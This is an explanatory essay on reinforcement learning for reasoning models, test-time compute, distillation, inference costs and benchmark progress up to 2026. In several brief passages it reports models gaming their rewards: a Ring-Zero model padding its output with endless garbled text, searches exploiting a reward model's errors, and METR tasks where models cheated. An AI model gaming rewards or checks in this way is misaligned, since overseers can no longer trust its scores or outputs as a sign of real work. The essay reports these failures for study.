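| Model | Parameters | Source of copied reasoning | RL training | RL as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
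| R1-Zero | 671 billion | None | 101,000 H800-hours | 3.8% of chip time |
| R1-distilled Qwen | 32 billion | R1 | None | 0 |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 253 billion | R1 | 140,000 H100-hours | Under 1% of compute |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | o3-mini | 90 steps, about 46,000 rollouts | Under 0.01% of compute |

Llama-Nemotron Ultra used both distillation and large-scale RL. It was first trained to imitate R1, but its RL stage then used more chip-hours than R1-Zero's. Its RL compute was small relative to pretraining only because Llama 3.1 405B, the model it came from, took so much compute to train. Phi-4-reasoning is a clearer case of distillation. It got impressive benchmark scores with less than a hundredth as many rollouts as R1-Zero, so RL can have done only a small part of the search for good solutions.

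### Ring-Zero: the same recipe with a trillion parameters

In July 2026, Tang and colleagues at Renmin University, the Chinese company Ant Group and two other universities published the first test of R1-Zero's approach on a larger model. Their base model has a trillion parameters, of which 63 billion are active at a time, and they used 320 Nvidia H200 chips.

Much of the recipe resembled the one in the R1 paper. The model attempted each problem 16 times and received rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. Like DeepSeek, the team limited how far the model could drift from a reference copy and replaced that copy every 400 steps. They started with a maximum response length of about 4,000 tokens and doubled it every 800 steps until it reached 64,000.

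In tests on the 104-billion-parameter model, training collapsed within about 800 steps unless the team corrected for numerical mismatch. It also collapsed without the limit on drift. When the format rule did not require the model to stop after its answer, the model learned to add endless garbled text.

After the first RL stage, the trillion-parameter model scored 89.1% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. It isn't clear how much of the difference came from size, since the two projects also used different base models, problems and objectives. The comparison with the 104-billion-parameter model isolates the effect of size better, because the RL settings were identical. The larger model scored about 18 points higher after 3,600 steps than the smaller one did after 5,200.

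The team then took the model's shortest correct solution to each problem, asked the model to cut redundant parts, and fine-tuned the original base model on the results. This raised the score to 92.3%, so imitation can evidently help even without a stronger model to copy. A second RL stage raised the score to 93.5%.

The larger model also had fewer of R1-Zero's problems with readability. It divided its work into numbered steps on its own, while the smaller one needed a special reward to do so. A judging model preferred its reasoning to that of four other strong models. But it picked up some habits, such as swearing when it found a mistake and calling its own ideas "genius", that the researchers trace to internet forums.

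Tang and colleagues also measured pass@1024, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. It rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They conclude that training has a "discovery" phase, in which the model becomes able to solve problems it could not solve before, followed by a "sharpening" phase, in which it gets more reliable at problems it can already solve occasionally.

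This result bears on a long-running dispute about whether RL adds new abilities to a model, but doesn't settle it. The team took the pass@1024 measurements early in training and later moved to harder problems, which might have led to more discovery. A plateau can also mean that a test has few solvable problems left. The team also argues that RL can never get past the limits of what a model learned in pretraining. That may be true, but they did not test it, for example by removing a topic from the pretraining text and checking whether RL could make up for the gap.

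After the second RL stage, the recipe alone brought the model to 92.5% on the 2026 AIME, not far behind GPT-5.5 at 98.3%. The model was much further behind on harder contests. It scored 78.1% on the February 2026 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, where GPT-5.5 scored 96.7%, and 72.7% on a set of olympiad-level questions, where GPT-5.5 scored 91.4%.

### What fast replication says about cost

Other companies caught up quickly, which supports part of the case for short timelines. It suggests that o1 did not depend on a secret that was hard to rediscover. A strong base model, a large set of problems with checkable answers and a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of chip time were enough to raise an AIME score by 62 points. These results support Amodei's claim that the early gains from RL were very cheap.

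The low price of R1's RL stage partly reflects what DeepSeek had already spent on pretraining. Such training was cheap only for a company that already had a good base model. Epoch AI considered building one to be most of the difficulty, since RL needs some right answers to reinforce.

Distilled models are much weaker evidence for RL. Phi-4-reasoning, which was distilled from o3-mini, cost little because OpenAI had already paid to train o3-mini. Counting such models as separate successes for RL makes progress look cheaper than it is. Distillation also makes benchmark scores a poor guide to spending on RL. Epoch AI concluded that nobody can judge how much RL a model has had from its benchmark scores alone.

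A company at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. It has to find solutions that no existing model produces reliably, write problems hard enough to improve its best model, and pay for the experiments that fail. R1 and its successors show how cheaply others can follow once a leader has demonstrated that something works, but they are little evidence of what the leader's next step will cost.

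## Spending more compute when the model answers

Models can now usefully spend much more time on one problem than o1 could. According to Noam Brown of OpenAI, o1 worked for seconds and o3 for minutes. The OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad worked for hours, and today's agent systems work for days or weeks.

The simplest way to use more compute is to write a longer chain of thought. Another way is to make many separate attempts at the problem and choose among them. A majority vote takes the most common final answer, while "best-of-N" takes the attempt that a verifier scores highest. In some newer systems, several copies of a model work in parallel as agents and improve on their first attempts before the system combines their results into one answer.

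### What many attempts can achieve

If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a p = 5% chance of success, the chance that all k = 50 attempts fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one success is about 92%. With ten attempts, it is about 40%. But for a problem with p = 0.1%, 50 attempts give only about a 5% chance, and reaching 90% takes about 2,300 attempts.

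A benchmark contains both easy and hard problems, so its pass@k rises more slowly than the formula would suggest for a problem of average difficulty. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) on five sets of mathematics and programming tasks. One was SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs, on which DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct (a model from before o1) fixed 15.9% in one attempt. If every bug had been equally hard, the model would have fixed 58% in five attempts. It fixed 30% in five attempts and 56% in 250, which was well above the best single-attempt result at the time, 43%.

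On most of the tasks, pass@k roughly followed the curve

pass@k ≈ exp(a · k^b)

where a and b are negative constants for a given model and task. A curve through the first and last SWE-bench results has a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. It predicts 27% for five attempts, close to the measured 30%, and about 65% for 1,000 attempts, which is an extrapolation. On a logarithmic axis, much of such a curve looks like a straight line.

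Repeated attempts can also save money. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 for the whole benchmark, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and fixed slightly fewer bugs. But repetition doesn't help when the chance that one attempt succeeds is practically zero. Eight older models from the Pythia family solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

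### Recognising the right attempt

In the SWE-bench results, the benchmark's tests identified the successful fixes. A programmer with a new bug may have no such tests, and would then have no easy way to choose among the candidate fixes from 250 attempts.

Majority voting needs no verifier, but it only works if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time. Fifty attempts will probably include two or three right answers and about ten copies of that wrong answer. More attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. Accuracy therefore levels off at the share of problems on which the model's most likely answer is correct.

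On MATH, Brown and colleagues found a large gap between how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced a right answer and how often any method selected one. The share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. Over the same range, the biggest improvement from any selection method was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The methods, which included voting and a reward model, all levelled off at around 100 attempts.

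An imperfect verifier also limits how much extra attempts can help. Suppose it accepts every correct attempt and 5% of the wrong ones. If 5% of the model's attempts are correct, about half of those the verifier accepts will be correct, but on a harder problem where only 0.1% are correct, that share falls to about 2%. Making more attempts doesn't change these proportions, so a harder problem needs a more accurate verifier as well as more attempts.

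Most of the rare correct answers came from sound reasoning. The researchers read 105 chains of thought that had led to correct answers on grade-school problems and judged over 90% to be sound, so a better verifier could have used the reasoning to identify correct answers. Automatic tests can also be unreliable. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests could give different results for the same fix, and on 35 of 122 competitive programming problems, they rejected some solutions known to be correct.

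### Trading training against thinking

Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo combined training with search during play well before reasoning models existed. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far one could replace the other. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Jones used the AlphaZero algorithm, which learns by playing against itself and looks ahead through a tree of possible moves, and then varied the size of that tree during play from 1 position to 512.

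On a 9 × 9 board, using ten times as much training compute reduced the search needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15, until there was no search left to remove. Jones had expected improving play through search to take much less compute than improving it through training, and later suggested that the two differ in scope, because search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

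Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, asked a similar question about language models a month before OpenAI announced o1. They ran a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 test problems from MATH and sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. They tried spending compute on searching through possible solutions with a process reward model, and on revising earlier answers with a model fine-tuned to do so.

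The best method depended on the problem's difficulty. A series of revisions worked best on easy problems, while harder ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the performance of ordinary best-of-N with up to four times less compute, for instance 64 attempts instead of 256. This comparison leaves out the considerable compute needed to estimate difficulty.

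On easy problems, accuracy fell as the search grew, because the search found solutions that exploited the reward model's errors. Some of these solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. When the model revised its answers, it turned about 38% of the correct ones into incorrect ones. The researchers dealt with this by choosing from the whole series of answers instead of taking the last.

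They then compared the small model with one about 14 times larger, giving both the same total compute for pretraining and answering. The small model saves on pretraining and can spend the savings on its answers. Per answer, its compute can grow by a factor of

M + 3(M − 1) / R

where M is the ratio of the models' sizes and R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use divided by the number it saw in pretraining. With M = 14 and R = 0.16, the small model gets about 258 times as much compute per answer. With R = 22 it gets only about 16 times as much, because the same savings have to cover far more answers.

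The small model generally did better than the larger one on easy and medium problems, or when R was low, but worse on hard problems, or when R was high. On the hardest fifth of problems, no way of spending extra compute on answers helped much. RL has since made models much better at using long chains of thought, so the exact boundary between where the small and larger models do better is out of date, but extra attempts still can't help much when a model has almost no chance of solving a problem.

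### Making a model keep thinking

After o1, many groups tried to reproduce the way its accuracy rose with more compute at answer time. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest method that would work. They selected 1,000 difficult and varied questions and collected reasoning and solutions for them from a Google model. Only about 54% of the solutions were correct. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

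"s1: Simple test-time scaling" introduced budget forcing, a method for controlling the length of a model's thinking. To shorten it, the software inserts the marker that ends the thinking, and the model has to answer. To lengthen it, the software blocks that marker and adds the word "Wait", after which the model continues and often checks its work.

The original Qwen model scored 26.7% on the 2024 AIME, the fine-tuned model scored 50%, and budget forcing raised that to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. The gains flattened after the software had stopped the model from ending its reasoning six times, and stopping it too often could send it into loops. Even with a majority vote over 64 attempts, the original model did not catch up with the fine-tuned one.

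Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, argues that most of the s1 curve comes from cutting the model off early. Any model does worse if it has to answer before it has finished working, so accuracy will rise with the length limit. Wu got similar curves from two Qwen models that had never trained on long reasoning.

Adding "Wait" did much less. In one example, a model wrongly said that 9.11 was larger than 9.8, corrected itself after the first "Wait", and returned to the wrong answer after the second. Across three runs, a Qwen model distilled from R1 stayed at 77.8% on the AIME after one "Wait" and after two, and kept the same answer about 98% of the time. Wu contrasts this with R1-Zero, which learned to reason at greater length during RL and improved as it did so. This is a fair criticism of the s1 curve, but it does not account for the jump from 26.7%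 to 50%.

### Shorter thoughts and parallel agents

If a model learns during RL how long to think, its developer can also train it not to waste tokens. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a model trained with rewards for correct answers and a penalty for thinking time. On tests including AIME, the model first improved by thinking for longer. The penalty then led to what Meta calls "thought compression", in which the model solved problems with far fewer tokens. After that, its solutions grew longer again and its performance improved further.

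*Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that RL with a fixed token budget improved accuracy within that budget, but the model gained less from extra thinking afterwards. The paper also reports that adding "Wait" to the output of a model trained this way used more tokens without restoring the gain.

Long chains of thought are also slow, because the model generates tokens one at a time. Muse Spark has a "Contemplating" mode in which several agents work at the same time. *Life After Llama*, an outside account of the model, says the agents propose solutions, refine them and combine the results. Meta reports that Muse Spark in this mode scores 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and 38% on FrontierScience Research. It also says that adding agents gives better performance than having one agent think for longer, with a comparable delay.

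Generating several answers in parallel saves time compared with generating one long chain of reasoning, but it doesn't necessarily save money. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on MATH problems with a later version of the s1 model. Majority voting over parallel answers reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster, but the single long chain used fewer tokens.

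### When longer thinking makes answers worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek on tasks designed so that longer reasoning might lower accuracy. The simplest task is to say how many fruits you have when you have, for example, an apple and an orange. The answer is always two, but the prompt also contains irrelevant probabilities or computer code.

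Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning. When the researchers asked for more reasoning, its accuracy dropped to 85–90% with irrelevant mathematics and to about 80% with irrelevant code. In its chains of thought, it tried to use every detail in the prompt. Not all reasoning models have this problem. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was steadier on the mathematics version and improved with more reasoning on the code version. On another task, predicting grades, longer reasoning led some models to rely on plausible but misleading features of the data. Giving them a few worked examples largely fixed this.

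The researchers also let the models choose how long to reason, sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractions in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest responses to 30% for the longest. It showed no such fall when the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves. The ranking is weaker evidence that length does harm, because mistakes may make a response longer. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in s1, and suspected that short responses are often those in which the model was on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking.

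Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. They designed their own tasks to expose failures, so the results show that longer thinking can hurt performance, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

A more practical limit is missing knowledge. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that longer reasoning did not reliably help on questions that depend on knowing facts. Snell and colleagues likewise expected extra compute to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the hard part is drawing inferences from it.

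Better training can remove some of these failures. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), a model that answers questions about sound got no clear benefit from longer reasoning after standard RL. When training also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose steadily with length to a peak of 76.5%. A penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

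### How much of the gain came from longer chains

A reasoning model differs from its predecessor both in its training and in how much it writes. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the effects of the two by comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model that 3.7 was built from.

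He used data from Epoch AI to plot the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it generated, and drew a trend line through them. He then measured how far the older model fell below that line at its shorter output length. He counted this gap as the gain from RL at equal length, and the rest of the improvement as the gain from longer outputs.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
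|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the newer model's chains were up to 30 times as long. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier credited about half of the improvement to RL, based on how well the model did with thinking turned off. But even with thinking off, the model wrote about twice as much as its predecessor, which Ord's method takes into account.

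The calculation covers one pair of models from one company, and Ord's guess about the starting model may be wrong, though he thinks an error there would only strengthen his conclusion. The 92% also depends on using a straight trend line near the bottom of the scale, where a curve would be more realistic. Ord says longer chains still account for most of the gain with a curve.

Ord's percentages show that most of the benefit arrives only if someone pays for the longer answers. They don't measure how much RL matters, because the older model could not have got the same results just by writing 30 times as much. RL taught the newer model to use the extra length. The s1 experiment supports this, since fine-tuning on long reasoning did more for the Qwen model than 64 votes did.

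He concludes from this that progress from ever longer chains would be much more expensive to use than progress from better training. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but a chain 30 times as long costs about 30 times as much each time a customer uses the model. By his account, the major companies were already beginning to spend more on running their models than on training them.

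### Whether the cost lasts

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agrees that RL makes harder tasks possible largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, which users must pay for. But it argues that the price of reaching any given level of capability soon falls.

Epoch's main example is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, which would be fivefold over a year. Epoch's very rough estimate of the general trend is a five- to tenfold fall each year. If a task cost $50,000 when a model first managed it and the price fell tenfold a year, it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after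 two.

Costs have fallen because smaller models learn from the outputs of larger ones, better software and chips lower the price of each token, and developers train models to reason more concisely. Epoch AI cites Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned much more briefly than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Noam Brown suggests that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year, a ten-thousandfold fall that would be far outside Epoch's range.

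Epoch also cautions that benchmark prices may exaggerate the trend, because distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, and that there may be a minimum size below which models cannot work well as general agents. Part of Ord's point still holds, because falling prices help those who can wait, but anyone who wants the newest capability still pays the opening price.

For timelines, the comparison between that opening price and the cost of human labour matters more. METR, a research organisation, measures AI agents by their "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord objects that METR's time-horizon charts leave out what the agents cost. If an agent takes on tasks twice as long but costs four times as much to run, its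 hourly cost has doubled. He found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially for frontier agents.

An analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion. It calculated the ratio of the cost of using an AI agent to the cost of paying a human for the same task. For tasks at each model's time horizon, this ratio had not increased across successive frontier models. Among the tasks that models completed, longer ones did not have higher ratios than shorter ones. Even with AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months.

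This is better evidence about replacing human labour than the price of a benchmark score, because it compares the cost of completed tasks with human wages, though it covers only the kinds of task that METR measures. It suggests that rising spending per task did not drive the growth in time horizons. Redwood concludes that if companies started spending more relative to human wages, the extra compute could lengthen time horizons beyond the current trend and bring timelines forward.

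## The jumps in mathematics and coding since 2024

The best AI models now score at or near 100% on mathematics tests that their predecessors failed one or two years earlier, and they can complete much longer software tasks.

| Test | What it measures | Results |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | Contest problems with short answers | 2024 exam: GPT-4o 9–12%, o1 74%. 2026 exam: GPT-5.5 98% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests, rated against human entrants | GPT-4o 808, o1-preview 1,258, o1 1,673 (all 2024), R1 2,029 (January 2025) |
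| International Mathematical Olympiad | Full proofs, marked by judges | 2024: four of six problems. 2025: 35 of 42 points. 2026: 42 of 42 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The hardest FrontierMath problems | July 2025: about 5%. September 2026: 97.6%, on a corrected set |
| METR's time horizon | Length of software task that an agent completes half the time | GPT-4o 9 minutes (November 2024), o3 91 minutes (April 2025), roughly 17 hours (April 2026) |

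In its o1 announcement, OpenAI gave two AIME scores for GPT-4o, 12% in the text and 9.3% in the appendix. o1's Codeforces rating placed it in the 89th percentile of human competitors, compared with the 11th for GPT-4o.

The International Mathematical Olympiad requires complete proofs, not just correct final answers. In 2024, Google's AlphaProof and a companion system solved four of the six problems, and in 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote got full marks, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). A system from Huawei did too. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), the companies received the problems after the students had finished, worked to a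 time limit, and sent their solutions to the organisers for marking. An investor reported perfect scores for four more models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, but AI agents had marked those, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026).

The two FrontierMath scores come from different sets of problems. Tier 4 launched with 50 problems, which Epoch AI replaced in June 2026 with a corrected set of 43. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new set. Faulty answers may have lowered the early scores, but probably not by enough to explain much of the rise.

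The METR figures for GPT-4o and o3 appear in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The 17-hour figure comes from the website Globaia, which notes that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. METR has also revised its task set, and its recent results depend partly on how it counts attempts in which a model cheated.

These results don't show what caused the improvement. Developers were training models with more RL and letting them think for longer, but they were also improving their data, tools and pretraining.

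### Models that share a base

Outsiders can best isolate the effect of reasoning training by comparing two models that a company built from the same base model. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are one such pair. Another is the two versions of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 that Alibaba released in July 2025, one that answers directly and one that reasons before answering.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 less than four weeks apart, but V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. The two Qwen3 models score 139.0 and 144.8. Both gaps are about six points, which is what the best non-reasoning models gained in a year.

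Neither gap measures the effect of RL alone. R1 also went through supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier reasoning model, which narrows the difference between V3 and R1. On METR's software tasks, R1's time horizon was 27 minutes and V3's was 18, with widely overlapping uncertainty ranges.

The gap between GPT-4o and o1 is about 13 points, but OpenAI has not confirmed that the two models share a base model. The comparison is even less certain for o3, which OpenAI may have built on GPT-4.1.

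### Ho and Berg's estimate

In Epoch AI's August 2025 essay *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg tried to measure the value of reasoning training by estimating how much more pretraining compute a model like GPT-4o would have needed to match o1.

They first fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models, which predicts a score for any amount of pretraining compute. They then found the point at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score. The compute-equivalent gain is

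G = C_match / C_base

where C_match is the compute at that point and C_base is the compute that went into the non-reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, o1 did as well as the curve predicts for a model with nine times GPT-4o's compute, so G is about 9.

Ho and Berg repeated this for two mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. Ho and Berg thought that, at least on these benchmarks, the gain was plausibly larger than the one from the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

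Users can turn off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking, which also makes it possible to separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. With thinking off, the model still beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and this accounted for about half of the total gain. The two effects multiply, so a tenfold gain would mean roughly threefold from each.

Ord's analysis of the same two Claude models attributed only 8% to 37% of the gain to training. This is partly because the newer model writes more text even with thinking off, and Ord counted the gain from that extra text as an effect of longer output. He also measured the gain in percentage points on a test, whereas Ho and Berg measured it in equivalent compute.

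The tenfold figure is very uncertain, as Ho and Berg say. They had few models to fit, some of the test problems may have been in the training data, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from 3.5 in more than its reasoning training. The curve also ignores improvements in pretraining methods. Later GPT models used better methods as well as more compute, so the curve overstates the effect of compute and may understate the gain from reasoning.

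More fundamentally, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* classes RLVR among the important changes that can't really be measured as efficiency. For example, a large G compares the reasoning model with a model that nobody could have trained, since nobody has enough text for a pretraining run many times larger than today's largest.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Each earlier generation of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released that February. GPT-5 was still much better, with an ECI score of 150.0 against 137.6.

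Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to the high returns on post-training, meaning all training after pretraining. Developers had typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With the new reasoning methods, they could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of improved post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older post-training.

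OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model because post-training a large one would have needed more experiments, data and time, and it was under pressure from competitors to release something soon.

GPT-4.5 wasn't a failure of pretraining, though. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5, with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, did at least as well as that trend predicted. But the gain was expensive, and smaller models could match it in some areas. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

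The comparison shows that a bigger training run can't explain GPT-5's lead, but it doesn't show that RL accounts for all of it. A larger model may have written some of GPT-5's training data, in which case the estimate omits some of the compute behind GPT-5. Epoch's figures also cover only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5.

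### When progress sped up

If reasoning models caused the faster progress, it should have begun when they appeared. Epoch AI looked for a change of pace by fitting a line with one bend to the highest ECI scores from late 2021 to December 2025. The best fit bends on 8 April 2024, when progress speeds up from about 8 to 15 points a year. A bent line fitted better than a straight one in 80–90% of resampled versions of the data, depending on the statistical criterion.

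Epoch's estimate of when progress accelerated fits poorly with the simple explanation that reasoning models caused it. The 90% interval runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, but OpenAI didn't release o1-preview, the first reasoning model on sale, until September 2024. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons put the change in October 2024, which fits better.

Non-reasoning models began improving faster too. In the Epoch AI data, the best non-reasoning score rose by only 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and an updated GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by another 10 points over the next eleven months, ending with GPT-4.5. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the early rate may be too low. Still, something other than long chains of thought was improving models in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's October version had a METR time horizon of 30 minutes, compared with 22 for o1-preview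 and 9 for GPT-4o, though the margins of error are wide. Anthropic hasn't published how it trained the model, and RL on code may have contributed even though it isn't a reasoning model.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch's September update puts the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Its two trend lines are nearly 5 points apart on the day o1-preview came out.

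This is good evidence that reasoning models improved faster, but comparing two groups of models can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of other changes that happened at the same time. Epoch AI acknowledges that heavier use of RL, more inference-time compute and models that produce reasoning tokens all arrived within the same few months.

A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It tests whether a model can write working machine-learning code in five attempts without outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies had not focused their RL training on this kind of task, but Epoch also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

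The exact date and size of the acceleration are easy to overinterpret. Epoch AI notes that real accelerations may be gradual, in which case no single date is right. *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where the size of a point depends on how the scale's designers chose to model the results. Gaining points twice as fast therefore doesn't necessarily mean that useful ability is growing twice as fast.

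The newest assessment makes attribution harder still, because AI that speeds up AI research can improve every part of training at once. Globaia cites a METR report of 5 November 2026 that examined this speedup at Anthropic and estimated that the pace of progress there has about doubled. METR also said that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

### Data, familiar questions and extra attempts

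*Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that better training data accounts for much of what people describe as better algorithms. It names RLVR as one of the main exceptions, along with mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. But both depend heavily on good datasets. When a company buys thousands of expert-written problems and trains on them with RL, it improves its data and its algorithm together, so the gain can't be divided cleanly between the two.

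Models may also have been trained on the test questions. A commenter on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* warns that developers tune later models more closely to benchmarks, and that more questions leak into training data over time. In coding, OpenAI found that frontier models had been trained on some SWE-bench Verified problems and that many of the benchmark's tests were faulty, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Leaks can't easily explain the olympiad results, because each year's problems are new. The same applies to a new AIME exam if the model finished training before the exam.

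Extra attempts can raise a score without any change to the model. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further in programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, under the same rules as the human contestants. The model wrote many candidate programs, and OpenAI's software chose 50 per problem to submit. These scored 213 points, while choosing at random would have scored 156 on average. When the model was allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, its score rose to 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

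Extra attempts alone don't explain o1's lead over GPT-4o. On the 2024 AIME, a majority vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score from 9% to 13%, far below the 74% o1 scored with one attempt per problem. Voting raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 answers with a learned scoring model raised it to 93%.

Tools and spending also complicate the comparison. *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry* reports that tools raised o4-mini's score on one difficult test with questions about images by more than 3 percentage points, to 17.7%. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models. Public results often omit the details needed to adjust for these differences. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) notes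 that neither Huawei nor RedNote published enough to compare their olympiad systems' size, compute or number of attempts.

### Uneven gains at the start

The first reasoning models improved much less on some tests than on others. ARC-AGI consists of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), from the organisation that runs the test, gave these results on the day after OpenAI's announcement:

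| Model | Public puzzles | Semi-private puzzles | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 0.3 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 0.3 minutes |
| o1-mini | 12.8% | 9.5% | 3.0 minutes |
| o1-preview | 21.2% | 18% | 4.2 minutes |

o1-preview did better than GPT-4o but only about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model that took less than a tenth of the time. Ryan Greenblatt had already reached 43% with GPT-4o by generating 2,048 programs per puzzle and checking them against the examples. ARC Prize suggested that o1 did well when a problem called for familiar patterns of reasoning, which its training had reinforced, and would struggle when it had to invent new ones. It concluded that AGI would require new ideas.

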